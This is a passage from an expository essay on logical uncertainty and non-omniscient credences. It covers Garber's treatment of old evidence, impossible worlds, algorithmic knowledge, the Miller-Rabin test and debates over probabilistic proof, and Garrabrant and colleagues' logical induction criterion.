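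Hacking replaced them with personally possible worlds, those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or anything else. On this view, a credence is irrational only if it leads to losses in all of these worlds. The student's credence of 0.5 is not irrational, because she has not yet ruled out a world in which Q is odd and the ticket pays.

This demand is weaker than standard coherence, but it becomes stricter as she reasons. For example, she might consider three sentences: the first sum is even, the second sum is even, and Q is even. Before she notices that Q is the product of the two sums, all eight combinations of true and false are open to her, and she may have any credences in the three sentences. Once she notices, only four combinations remain, since Q is even exactly when at least one of the sums is. Her credence that Q is even must now be at least the larger of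 her credences in the other two sentences, and at most those two credences added together.

However, the rule requires almost nothing of someone who has done no reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues complain that proposals of this sort relax the constraint until somebody has proved the connection, but leave open what the credences should be before then, which is when the student needs them.

Sinan Dogramaci's *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) makes the harsher complaint that the rule seems to require nothing, because any statement might look possibly false to somebody. Pettigrew replies that there may be no statement that *everyone* must be certain of, but each person must still be certain of whatever they have settled by their own thinking. He has derived one law of logic many times while teaching it, so he would be irrational to give it a credence of 0.5, though a beginner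 might not be. This answer seems fair, but it depends on his further claim that a person can't rule out every world in which a statement is false without realising it. People often rule out some of those worlds on one day and the rest on another, and never put the two results together.

### Old evidence

It might seem acceptable to treat certainty about logic as an idealisation, harmless as long as the theory is for learning about the physical world. Clark Glymour found a difficulty in exactly that use of it. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory didn't account for. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new equations accounted for it, and this counted strongly in their favour. Write T for the new theory and E for the old evidence. As E was already certain, its probability was 1 with or without T, and Bayes' rule gives

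$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(T) \times P(E \mid T)}{P(E)} = \frac{P(T) \times 1}{1} = P(T)$$

So the evidence about Mercury should have made no difference to anyone's confidence in T.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber answers that Einstein already knew the evidence E and learned that his theory T entails it. Standard coherence does not allow for such news, since an ideal reasoner would have seen what T entails as soon as someone wrote T down. Garber thought it absurd to treat logical and empirical ignorance so differently. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

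Garber's solution is to give up on a single language for the whole of science. For each problem, the reasoner lists the few sentences that matter and treats them as atoms, with no inner structure. "T entails E" is also an atom. A possible world is then any way of marking the atoms true or false. "T entails E" is false in some of these worlds, so a credence below 1 in it does not lead to a sure loss. To make the atom behave like an entailment, Garber requires the credence in E to be 1 given that T is true and that T entails E. He proves that a reasoner who meets this requirement can still be uncertain about almost any entailment.

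In his numerical example, E is certain and the other credences are as follows:

| | T entails E | T does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| **T is true** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **T is false** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The reasoner's credence in T starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the reasoner learns that T entails E, they rule out the cases in the right-hand column, and their credence in T rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

Garber considered a simpler account, in which someone who learns that T entails E raises their credence in E given T to 1, then adjusts their other credences in any way that restores coherence. But this would allow confidence in T to rise, fall or stay the same. It would also change nothing in Einstein's case, because the credence in E given T was already 1.

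Garber's account determines the new credence in T once the table is filled in, but it gives little guidance on how to fill it in. If the top row were 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.3, T would again start at 0.4, but the same discovery would lower it to 0.25. These figures satisfy all of Garber's conditions. He has therefore shown that discovering an entailment *can* support a theory, but not why Einstein's discovery should have. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson have proposed further conditions to address this. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, finds serious internal difficulties in both versions and argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem. He thinks the classical theory already has a straightforward answer to it. Glymour accepted that what matters is the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence, but he thought the interesting question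 was what sort of connection it has to be, and that degrees of belief had little to do with it.

The device suits the student's case, whatever its merits as history of science. Her atoms are "Q is even" and "the display shows 'even'". All four rows of her original table are now allowed, and Bayes' rule gives her a probability of 0.99, as before.

The student still has to be certain of everything that follows from the pattern of "and", "or", "not" and "if" among her atoms. One such truth is Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". Pettigrew observes that a first-year student who has just begun checking it with a truth table is surely not irrational to be unsure of it. That table has only four rows, but a table for forty atoms has more than a trillion. Garber's method also leaves out any connection that nobody has thought to add. For example, if the student adds atoms for the parities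 of the two sums, she has to supply by hand the fact that Q is their product.

### How much logic to require

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, Gaifman (2004) applies credences to a limited stock of sentences and requires them to respect only the logical relations that the reasoner can establish within that stock. Suppose the stock for the program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 contains its starting state, its rules and the sentence "it prints 'even'", but not the thousand states in between. The reasoner then can't prove the sentence by tracing the program, so a credence of 0.5 in it is permissible. Adding all those states makes the proof available, and the credence must then be 1.

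This reflects the fact that people can reason only with the steps they are aware of. But a person then no longer has a single credence in a sentence at a given time, only a credence relative to a stock, and the stock changes with the context. The student's 0.5 and 0.75 would both be right, each for its own stock, which doesn't help her decide which to bet on.

Jaakko Hintikka's *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975) instead asks which worlds a person has to consider. In the logic of knowledge Hintikka founded, a person knows whatever is true in every world compatible with their knowledge, so they know all of mathematics. He proposed including some worlds that look possible but contain a contradiction that only a long deduction would reveal. The student can then give half her credence to worlds in which Q is odd. Hacking's personally possible worlds also include such worlds, and Pettigrew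 leaves open what sort of thing they are, as long as each one determines whether a given sentence is true.

It is hard to say which impossible worlds to admit. Admitting all of them would let a person rationally doubt that 2 + 2 = 4, but admitting only those without an *obvious* mistake would rule out too many. Suppose that in some world the adding program starts at (1, 0) and follows its rules, yet prints "odd". Somewhere in the thousand steps, one state must fail to lead to the next, so that world gets an easy addition wrong. Ruling out all such worlds would make the student omniscient again, for the reason Hume gave about long additions. So any world that leaves room for doubt about a long calculation contains a mistake that a child could spot if somebody pointed to it.

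### Facts about sentences, and divided minds

Robert Stalnaker kept the possible worlds but gave a different account of what people are uncertain about. In *Inquiry* (1984) he treated the content of a belief as the set of worlds in which it is true. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Q is even" are true in exactly the same worlds, so they express the same truth. On this account there is only one necessary truth, and everyone believes it. The student doesn't know that the *sentence* "Q is even" expresses that truth. This fact is contingent, because the words and symbols could have meant something else. Her 0.5 is an ordinary credence about a contingent fact, and a display can be evidence for that fact.

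This account has the considerable advantage of treating the calculator's report like any other report. But the student doesn't seem to be in doubt about language. She knows what "even" means and what each symbol in the formula stands for. In every possible world where those symbols mean what she knows them to mean, the sentence "Q is even" is true. So if she puts together everything she knows about the notation, she has no room to doubt that Q is even.

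The obvious reply is that she hasn't put it together, and Stalnaker held that people's beliefs come in separate pieces. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo build this idea into a decision theory in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", though they would readily say that "dreamt" is a word if asked. They can use the information to answer the second question but not the first. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind by a family of credence functions, one for each kind of choice the person might face. As the person's attention moves from one question to the next, further obvious logical information becomes available. When the student is asked about Q, her credence is 0.5. If she attends to the shape of the formula, she sees that it is a product, and her next credence can take account of that.

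This also explains how someone can have done all the work needed to rule out a possibility and still not have ruled it out. But a theory of this kind needs a lot of input, because it has to specify which credences go with which choices and what counts as obvious. What counts as obvious is the same hard question that the impossible worlds raised.

### Learning a logical fact, and paying for it

None of this yet shows how credences should change when someone learns a logical fact. If the student already has a credence in the sentence she learns, Pettigrew recommends the ordinary Bayesian rule, but often she has none. For example, when she noticed that Q was a product, she ruled out some combinations that had seemed possible, but she did not confirm a hypothesis she had been considering.

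For such cases his rule is to find weights for the personally possible worlds that reproduce her present credences, remove the worlds that she has ruled out, and scale up the rest. Suppose her credence was 0.5 in each of the three sentences about Q and the two sums, and that she spread her weights evenly:

| First sum | Second sum | Q | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 1/8 | 1/4 |
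| even | odd | even | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| odd | even | even | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| odd | odd | odd | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| the four combinations that conflict with the product | | | 1/2 in total | 0 |

Her credence that Q is even rises to 0.75, the figure she reached when she first noticed the product. But the rule would also have let her put half her weight on "all three are even" and half on "all three are odd". That gives the same three credences of 0.5, and noticing the product then changes nothing.

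Pettigrew supports the rule with two proofs. The first shows that if an agent's plan for changing her credences breaks the rule, a bookmaker can offer her bets now and later that together lose her money in every personally possible world. The second shows that if her plan breaks the rule, some other combination of current credences and plan would be more accurate in all of those worlds, when the penalties for inaccuracy at the two times are added.

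A person could satisfy these rules by never thinking, since someone who rules nothing out breaks no constraint. Hacking had already used a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good to explain why thinking is worthwhile. Before a decision, a person who will update correctly can expect to do at least as well with free information as without it, and better if the information might change their choice. Thinking takes time and effort, so it is worth doing when the expected gain outweighs them. Pettigrew adds that the theorem also holds for accuracy.

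If the prize for naming Savage's digit is $10, a guess among ten digits is worth $1 and knowing the digit is worth $10, so the computation is worth up to $9. Suppose instead that the student gets $10 for naming the correct parity of Q. Before she uses the calculator, a perfect calculation is worth $5 to her. After the calculator shows "even", she can expect $9.90 by answering "even", so a perfect calculation is worth only 10 cents. Her own long working, which goes wrong one time in twenty, is now worth nothing, because if it came out "odd" she would still be 84% confident that Q is even and would give the same answer.

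This comes close to allowing for the effort of thinking, which Savage doubted anyone could do. It also explains why missing an easy entailment is worse than missing a hard one, without drawing a line between the obvious and the obscure. Part of his worry remains, because working out whether a calculation is worth the effort is itself a calculation that takes effort.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers would keep the original requirement. Declan Smithies argues in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015) that rationality demands certainty about all logical truths but not about empirical ones. On his view, the logical fact itself justifies a belief about logic, and working through a proof lets a person use that justification but does not create it. So the student already has justification for being certain that Q is even, though she can't yet base a belief on it. Nobody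 should blame her for that, any more than for failing to meet other ideals that humans can't reach.

Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion by considering the resources that thinking uses. For an agent with unlimited memory and speed, logical reasoning uses no resources, so by Good's theorem the agent must do all of it. Observing the world may still use resources, so the same agent may rationally remain ignorant of empirical facts. Dogramaci rejects the appeal to an ideal, however "ideally rational" is understood, and thinks that logic governs how people should reason from one credence to another, not what their credences should be at a given moment.

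Smithies may well be right that perfect reasoning would lead to certainty, but becoming certain of an answer doesn't necessarily bring the student closer to that ideal. If she picked "even" or "odd" at random and became certain of it, she would match the ideal reasoner half the time. Her penalty for inaccuracy would be 0 or 1 with equal chances, an average of 0.5, while her present credence of 0.5 gives her a penalty of 0.25 whether Q is true or false.

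## How much a fallible algorithm's answer supports a logical fact

A student with a calculator and a student without one can accept the same axioms, so the same things follow from their beliefs, but only the student with the calculator can find out Q's parity in a minute. In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi define knowledge to account for this difference.

Under Hintikka's definition, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every world compatible with the agent's information. This is called implicit knowledge, and it is useful to a designer who wants to describe what information a machine has. But an agent that has to act on its knowledge must also be able to compute it. The model of algorithmic knowledge therefore gives each agent an algorithm that takes a statement and the agent's data and answers "yes", "no" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge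 of the statement if the answer is "yes". "No" means only that the agent does not know the statement to be true, and "?" means that the algorithm could not work out whether the agent knows it.

Two agents with the same data can now know different things. An expert and a novice at blackjack may see the same cards, but the expert has a better algorithm. An agent also has to know which algorithm to use. Suppose the student has two programs, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". One of them must be right about Q, but she does not know which. Halpern and colleagues therefore make the algorithm part of the agent's state.

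The definition doesn't require the algorithm to be right. They call an algorithm sound if its "yes" and "no" answers are always correct, so even a program that always answers "?" is sound. The student's calculator isn't sound, and they concede that algorithmic knowledge from an unsound algorithm is really a kind of belief.

### Putting the proof into the definition

In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella replaces the algorithm with a set of deduction rules. The agent starts from its observations and explicitly knows whatever the rules derive from them. An agent with an arbitrary algorithm might know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, but this can't happen if the agent's rules include the step from those two statements to q. One of Pucella's examples is an eavesdropper who can read an encrypted message only after deriving its key from other messages.

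Because a derivation of any length counts, an agent with the rules of Robinson arithmetic would explicitly know the output of every program that halts, even one that runs for a trillion steps. To model what an agent could feasibly know, Pucella suggests choosing rules whose consequences a fast algorithm can determine.

Justification logic, which Sergei Artemov began to develop in the 1990s, makes the length of the reasoning visible. Instead of "the agent knows F", it has formulas such as t:F, which means that t is a justification for F. In Artemov's original version, t stands for a proof. One of the axioms is

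$$s{:}(F \rightarrow G) \rightarrow \big(t{:}F \rightarrow (s \cdot t){:}G\big)$$

If s proves that F implies G, and t proves F, then s and t together prove G. The expression for the proof grows with each inference, so attributing a thousand-step trace of a program to someone takes a much longer formula than attributing a short proof to them.

Naming the proof also removes the difficulty that Löb found. Peano Arithmetic cannot in general prove "if F has a proof, then F", but it can prove "if t is a proof of F, then F" for any particular t. If t is a proof of F, Peano Arithmetic can prove F by following t. If t isn't, Peano Arithmetic can prove by a finite check that the "if" part is false, and the implication follows.

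The calculator gives the student no proof to put in the formula. Later justification logics allow fallible justifications by dropping the axiom that t:F implies F, but dropping it does not alone determine how strongly a display of "even" supports that answer.

### Weight of evidence

Q's parity has no chance of being otherwise, but the calculator's display does. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, use this to measure the support that a fallible algorithm's answer gives. They consider how probable the answer is under each hypothesis, and do not assume any prior for the hypotheses themselves. The weight that an observation ob gives to a hypothesis h is

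$$w(ob, h) = \frac{\mu_h(ob)}{\sum_{h'} \mu_{h'}(ob)}$$

where μ_h(ob) is the probability of the observation if h is true, and the sum covers all the hypotheses. For the student's calculator,

$$w(\text{"even"}, Q \text{ is even}) = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01} = 0.99$$

If w is the weight and p is the prior, the posterior is

$$\frac{wp}{wp + (1-w)(1-p)}$$

With a weight of 0.99, this gives the same posteriors she reached earlier from priors of 0.5 and 0.75. Halpern and Pucella warn against treating weights as probabilities, even though the weights of the competing hypotheses add up to 1. People with different priors can agree about the weight of a display and still disagree about how probable Q is.

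The calculator's overall success rate doesn't determine the weight. Suppose a broken calculator shows "even" for every input. It will be right 99% of the time on a test where 99 of the 100 answers are even. But it is as likely to show "even" for an odd number as for an even one, so the weight is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the display supports neither hypothesis.

An algorithm can also be fallible in only one direction. In one of their examples, Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and he tosses it once to find out which. Heads gives the double-headed hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3. Tails gives it a weight of 0, so the coin must be fair.

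### A test for primes

The Miller-Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed between 1976 and 1980, is one-sided in the same way. It looks for evidence that an odd number n is composite, which means that n is a product of smaller numbers. It works as follows:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is an odd number, d. If this takes s halvings, then n − 1 = 2^s × d.
2. Choose a number b at random from 2 to n − 2.
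3. Find the remainder when n divides b^d. Then square the remainder up to s − 1 times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by n.
4. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is composite, and b is a witness to this.

Take n = 91. Since n − 1 = 2 × 45, the test needs no squaring. If b is 2, the remainder of 2^45 divided by 91 is 57, which is neither 1 nor 90. This proves that 91 is composite without finding its factors, 7 and 13. But if b is 9, the remainder is 1, and 91 passes. Of the 88 possible choices of b, 16 let 91 pass, so a single round fails to detect that 91 is composite about 18% of the time.

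Rabin proved that no odd composite passes a round with probability above one quarter. If the choices of b are independent, a composite passes ten rounds with probability at most 4^−10, which is less than one in a million. A prime always passes. The weight that ten passes give to "n is prime" is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4^{-10}} \approx 0.999999$$

The figure is "at least" because some composites are easier to detect than others. Halpern and Pucella therefore compute the weight for every possible chance that a composite passes, and give the lowest and highest results. For a single round, they use a weaker bound of one half and get a minimum weight of 2/3. With Rabin's bound of one quarter, the minimum is 4/5.

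A posterior needs a prior as well. Suppose a computer draws an odd 1,024-bit number at random. About one in 355 odd numbers of that size is prime, so the prior odds are 1 to 354. Ten passes multiply the odds by at least 4^10:

$$\frac{1}{354} \times 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 3{,}000$$

So the odds that the number is prime are now at least about 3,000 to 1. In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami infers from Rabin's bound, without using the prior, that after k rounds the answer "prime" is correct with probability above (4^k − 1)/4^k. For one round, that would be 3/4. But 355,000 of these random numbers include about 1,000 primes and 354,000 composites. If a quarter of the composites passed, 88,500 of them would pass along with the 1,000 primes, and the answer "prime" would be right about 1% of the time.

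Hardly any composites are that hard to detect. In 1993, Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved a bound which implies that a random odd 1,024-bit number that passes even one round has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being composite. The true odds are therefore far higher than 3,000 to 1.

### A number nobody drew at random

Suppose instead that a mathematician needs to know whether a particular 1,024-bit number that came up in a proof is prime. If it is composite, it still passes ten rounds with probability at most 4^−10, because b is chosen at random. But the number itself was not drawn at random, which was the basis for the prior odds of 1 to 354.

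She could still start from the frequency of primes among odd numbers of that size. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, objects that very simple facts about a number, such as its last digit, quickly change this figure. If the number ends in 3, it isn't divisible by 5, and the relevant frequency is about one in 284. If she checks that it isn't divisible by 3 either, the frequency is about one in 189. With enough arithmetic, the frequency would reach 0 or 1. She has to decide where to stop, and the same question made the student's prior for Q so shaky.

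Even the weight of evidence is problematic if an agent knows which number it is testing, because a logically omniscient agent would give the true hypothesis a weight of 1 without running the test. Halpern and Pucella avoid this by adding impossible worlds of the kind Hintikka proposed, which arithmetic rules out. The number is prime in one world and composite in several others, which differ in how many witnesses there are. This gives the correct weights without requiring a prior.

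They also suggest deciding without a prior by working backwards from the confidence the decision requires. After ten passes, anyone whose prior odds were better than about 1 to 10,600 should be at least 99% confident that the number is prime. Someone with a lower prior can run more rounds, and as Easwaran points out, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against. Going from a billion to one against to a million to one in favour takes at most 25 rounds. In practice, the missing prior therefore matters much less here than it does for the student, whose calculator has shown her only one display.

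More rounds can't remove every source of error, though. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a fault makes the computer display "prime" whatever the number is, that display can't raise the odds that the number is prime more than a billionfold, however many rounds the computer runs.

Repetition also helps only if the errors are random. If a program always used b = 2, the composite 2,047 (23 × 89) would pass every time. The student's calculator errs at random, so if she repeats the calculation and it shows "even" again, the two displays together have a weight of about 0.9999. If its errors came from a flaw in its design, as the Pentium's did, the second display would add nothing.

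### Fallis's case for probabilistic proofs

Mathematicians use probable primes for encryption, but they do not accept passing a probable-prime test as proof that a number is prime. The list of the largest known primes, for example, includes only numbers that someone has proved prime by deduction. In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to exclude probabilistic proofs, though they may have other reasons, such as taste. In two mailing-list messages the next year, *More on probabilistic proof* (1998) and *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis called some of these methods "epistemically on a par" with ordinary proofs and was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics* should publish their results.

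In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) considers which goals could justify the exclusion. Certainty can't justify it, because published proofs sometimes contain mistakes. Understanding can't either, because everyone accepts trial division as a proof of primality, even though dividing n by every number from 2 up to its square root doesn't help anyone understand why n is prime.

Fallis also argues that the Miller-Rabin test can be more reliable than trial division, because it needs far fewer calculations and its user can make bad luck as unlikely as they like. This seems right, but the main reason is that a single slip can make trial division go wrong, whereas the Miller-Rabin test goes wrong only if every round misses the fact that a number is composite. Suppose n is the product of two large primes. Someone using trial division will wrongly conclude that n is prime only if they slip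 when dividing by the smaller prime. If they slip once in a thousand divisions, the risk is about one in a thousand, however many other divisions there are. With the Miller-Rabin test, even if slips raised the chance of a miss to one in three per round, ten independent rounds would all miss only about once in 59,000 times.

Trial division guarantees the right answer about n if it is carried out correctly, but the Miller-Rabin test can still give a wrong one through bad luck. Fallis accepts that a wish for this guarantee would explain what mathematicians do, but finds this explanation unsatisfying because nobody can be sure of having made no slip. It is indeed hard to see why an error from bad luck should be worse than one from carelessness if the test's total risk of error is smaller.

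### Easwaran's reply

Easwaran accepts all this for the sake of argument, but thinks ordinary proofs have an advantage that Fallis missed. They are transferable, meaning an expert can be convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without trusting the author.

Someone who runs a Miller-Rabin test can publish the values of b they used, and readers can check that none of them is a witness. But readers can't tell whether the tester chose them at random. A dishonest tester could claim that 91 is prime and publish ten values that aren't witnesses: 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29, 38, 53 and 62. Fixing the list of values in advance doesn't help, because the tester might then choose a composite number that passes for every value on the list. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite that passes for every prime value of b below 307.

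Even a small chance of a false report can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the author would report ten passes whatever the number was. The probability of the report if the number is composite is then about one in a thousand rather than one in a million. If the prior odds that the number is prime were 1 to 354, the report raises them to only about 2.8 to 1. The author, who saw the random choices being made, can put the odds at about 3,000 to 1.

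Easwaran regards transferability as a virtue for a community. It lets other people recheck old results when standards of rigour change, but a mathematician who worked alone would have no use for it. Fallis reports in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that this leaves a gap in the earlier argument, which had considered only the goals of individual mathematicians.

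Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers don't have to trust the author's random numbers, because they can rerun the test with their own. The author only needs to tell them that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime and that the Miller-Rabin test will confirm it. Readers of ordinary proofs also have to supply steps themselves. If a proof relies on 3/10 being less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and another may compare decimals.

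Easwaran had already considered rerunning the test, and thought that it gives readers new evidence rather than the author's argument, much as repeating an experiment does. That is true, but Jackson's point matters more for most purposes, since a reader with a computer can become as confident as the author within minutes without trusting anyone. Easwaran does not insist that mathematicians should require transferability, and agrees with Fallis that they will have to debate whether easily replicated results are good enough.

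### The lottery objection

Hamami argues that even the person who ran the test doesn't know that n is prime. If she did, she could deduce that no number below n is a witness, including all those she never tried. The claim that a particular untried number is not a witness is like the claim that a particular lottery ticket will lose, which most philosophers think a ticket holder cannot know from the odds alone, however long they are. Hamami compares the test to an urn in which either all the balls are white or more than three quarters are black. Someone who draws ten balls at random, puts each one back, and sees only white can be very confident that the next ball won't be black, but Hamami doubts that they know it.

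Easwaran pointed out a difference between the test and a lottery. A ticket holder would expect to lose whether or not the ticket was going to win, but if n were composite, the test would very probably have shown it. Hamami accepts this but replies that the difference does not extend to the untried numbers. If one of them were a witness, the person would still believe that it wasn't.

This objection may exclude too much. The student gets one long calculation in twenty wrong. If she knows from her own working that Q is even, she can deduce that this calculation is not one of the wrong ones, which also sounds like claiming to know that a lottery ticket will lose. Hamami could say that the steps of her working give her reasons besides the odds. But then she knows her answer despite a one in twenty risk of error, while the person who ran the test doesn't know that n is prime, even though the risk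 there is one in 3,000 or less. Hamami allows that a passed test can still make it rational to believe that n is prime, and someone who has to bet on n needs only the odds.

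## Giving probabilities to outputs before they are computed

Those odds depend on a starting probability as well as on the test, and it was unclear how to choose that probability for a number that wasn't drawn at random. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015), Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for a program that could quickly assign such a probability to any mathematical sentence.

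The Benford test uses a fast-growing series of powers of 3. The first is 3^3, or 27, and the second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents (3 to the power 3 to the power 3...) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit, but we can still give a sensible probability that it is a 1. Under Benford's law, numbers in many mathematical series start with a 1 about 30.1% of the time (the exact figure is log₁₀ 2), and the ordinary powers of 3 provably follow this law. A program passes the test if it runs within a time limit and the probability it gives for the nth number starting with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

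A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the program, so the general version of the test covers every easily recognised series of sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. Truth values look like this when no short, fast program can pick out a part of the series where the share of true sentences differs from the overall share by more than chance would allow.

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues found a program that passes. To assign a probability to a new sentence, it tries many candidate probabilities and checks them against earlier sentences that it has had time to prove or refute. It challenges each candidate with categories that contain the new sentence. The candidate survives a challenge if a second category, simple to describe, also contains the sentence, and the share of truths among the settled sentences in both categories is close to the candidate. The permitted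 gap narrows as more sentences are settled. It is wider when the challenging category is complicated, because anyone who tries enough complicated categories will find one where the share of truths is unusual by chance. This is a reasonable answer to Easwaran's problem of where to stop adding facts about a number.

However, the program's probabilities for related sentences are not guaranteed to be consistent with each other. *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, addresses that half of the problem. Suppose a program outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, depending on its input. The probabilities of "it outputs 0 on input n" and "it outputs 1 on input n" should add up to at most 1 long before anyone runs it. The paper requires such consistency whenever a fast program can list the related sentences. But probabilities can meet this requirement without reflecting frequencies, for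 example by giving 0.9 to one value of an unknown digit and splitting the rest among the other nine.

### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* gets both properties from a single condition on prices. In this framework, a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.3. Garrabrant and colleagues describe three things that change from day to day:

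- A deductive process emits theorems and never withdraws one. For example, on day n it might have emitted every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A market gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1.
- Traders, which are programs, buy and sell shares at those prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day n is at most some fixed power of n.

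Most shares never pay out within any given period, so the definition needs a way to value what a trader holds. It uses every plausible world, meaning every way of marking sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems so far. If W is such a world and T_i is what the trader buys and sells on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, the trader's net worth in W after n days is

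$$W(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n)$$

A trader exploits the market if this figure, taken across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any series of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process emits the theorem on day 10, the trader never loses more than $4.50 in any plausible world. From then on, it gains 50 cents a day without limit, so these prices fail the criterion.

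The criterion is much weaker than the demand that nobody could ever make a sure profit from a person's credences. A bookmaker who knows that Q is even can take 49 cents from the student, but this isn't exploitation, because only a fast method that keeps winning counts. The criterion also addresses the complaint that Hacking's repair left open what credences should be before anyone has proved a connection.

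*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a share paid out only when someone proved its sentence, prices would measure how likely the sentence is to be provable, and shares of sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted would be worth nothing. Valuing shares in each plausible world avoids this. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, although neither A nor B will ever be proved.

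### Finding the day's prices

The prices depend on the traders' orders, which in turn depend on the prices. To resolve this circularity, the framework requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never makes a trader switch abruptly from buying to selling.

For a single sentence, suppose one trader's rule is to buy 3 − 10p shares when the price is p dollars. It buys one share at 20 cents, sells one at 40 cents and does nothing at 30 cents. A second trader buys 8 − 10p shares, so it does nothing at 80 cents. If the first has a weight of 1/2 and the second a weight of 1/4, their combined order is

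$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 10p) + \tfrac{1}{4}(8 - 10p) = 3.5 - 7.5p$$

which is zero at a price of about 47 cents. At that price the weighted orders cancel, and the two traders together can neither win nor lose.

With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. Consider an adjustment that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, and keeps the result between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the combined trader either makes no trade on a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, and none of these can make a profit in any world.

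The whole algorithm does the following on day n:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficiently computable one.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy that scales down its orders so that it cannot lose more than $b in any plausible world.
3. It adds all the copies together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b).
4. It searches through possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars in any world.

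The combined trader therefore gains less than $1 over all time. If some trader could exploit the market, one of its copies could too, and the combination would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains. The other copies' losses could cost the combination at most $2, so its gains would still be unlimited, contradicting the $1 limit.

Continuity also helps with programs like Contrary. Suppose that, for each n, a program computes the price on day n of the sentence "this program prints 'odd'", and prints "odd" only if the price is below 50 cents. No price above or below 50 cents can be right, but as n grows the prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side they will fall on.

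### A distant digit of pi

Take the sentences "the A(n)th digit of pi is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that the deductive process can't settle the nth sentence until long after day n. Each sentence is easy to write down, and a computer could in principle determine whether it is true. Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out digits that are more likely or less likely than the rest to be 7s.

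If the market kept pricing these sentences at 6 cents, a trader could buy them and gain about 4 cents per share on average. The trader would limit its risk by never holding more than one share whose sentence was still unsettled. If the market kept pricing them at 15 cents, another trader could profit by selling. So the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 10 cents as n grows. The same argument applies to the other nine values, and a separate theorem guarantees that the sum of the ten prices approaches $1.

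Here is how the prices might develop for one of these digits:

| Stage | Price of "it is a 7" | The ten prices added together |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prices reflect the pattern | anything from $0 to $1 | need not be $1 |
| While no feasible pattern is known | about $0.10 | about $1 |
| If a quick method showed that the digit is odd, and no more | about $0.20 | about $1 |
| After the process has emitted the digit | approaches $1 or $0 | approaches $1 |

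Like the student's 50%, the figure of 10 cents describes the reasoner, not the digit. The theorem also gives a precise condition under which a frequency among similar sentences is the right starting point, namely that no efficient method can divide those sentences into groups with different frequencies.

The guarantee applies to the series as a whole, though, and doesn't specify how far along the series the prices become accurate, so it doesn't ensure an accurate price for any particular digit.

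### What else follows from the criterion

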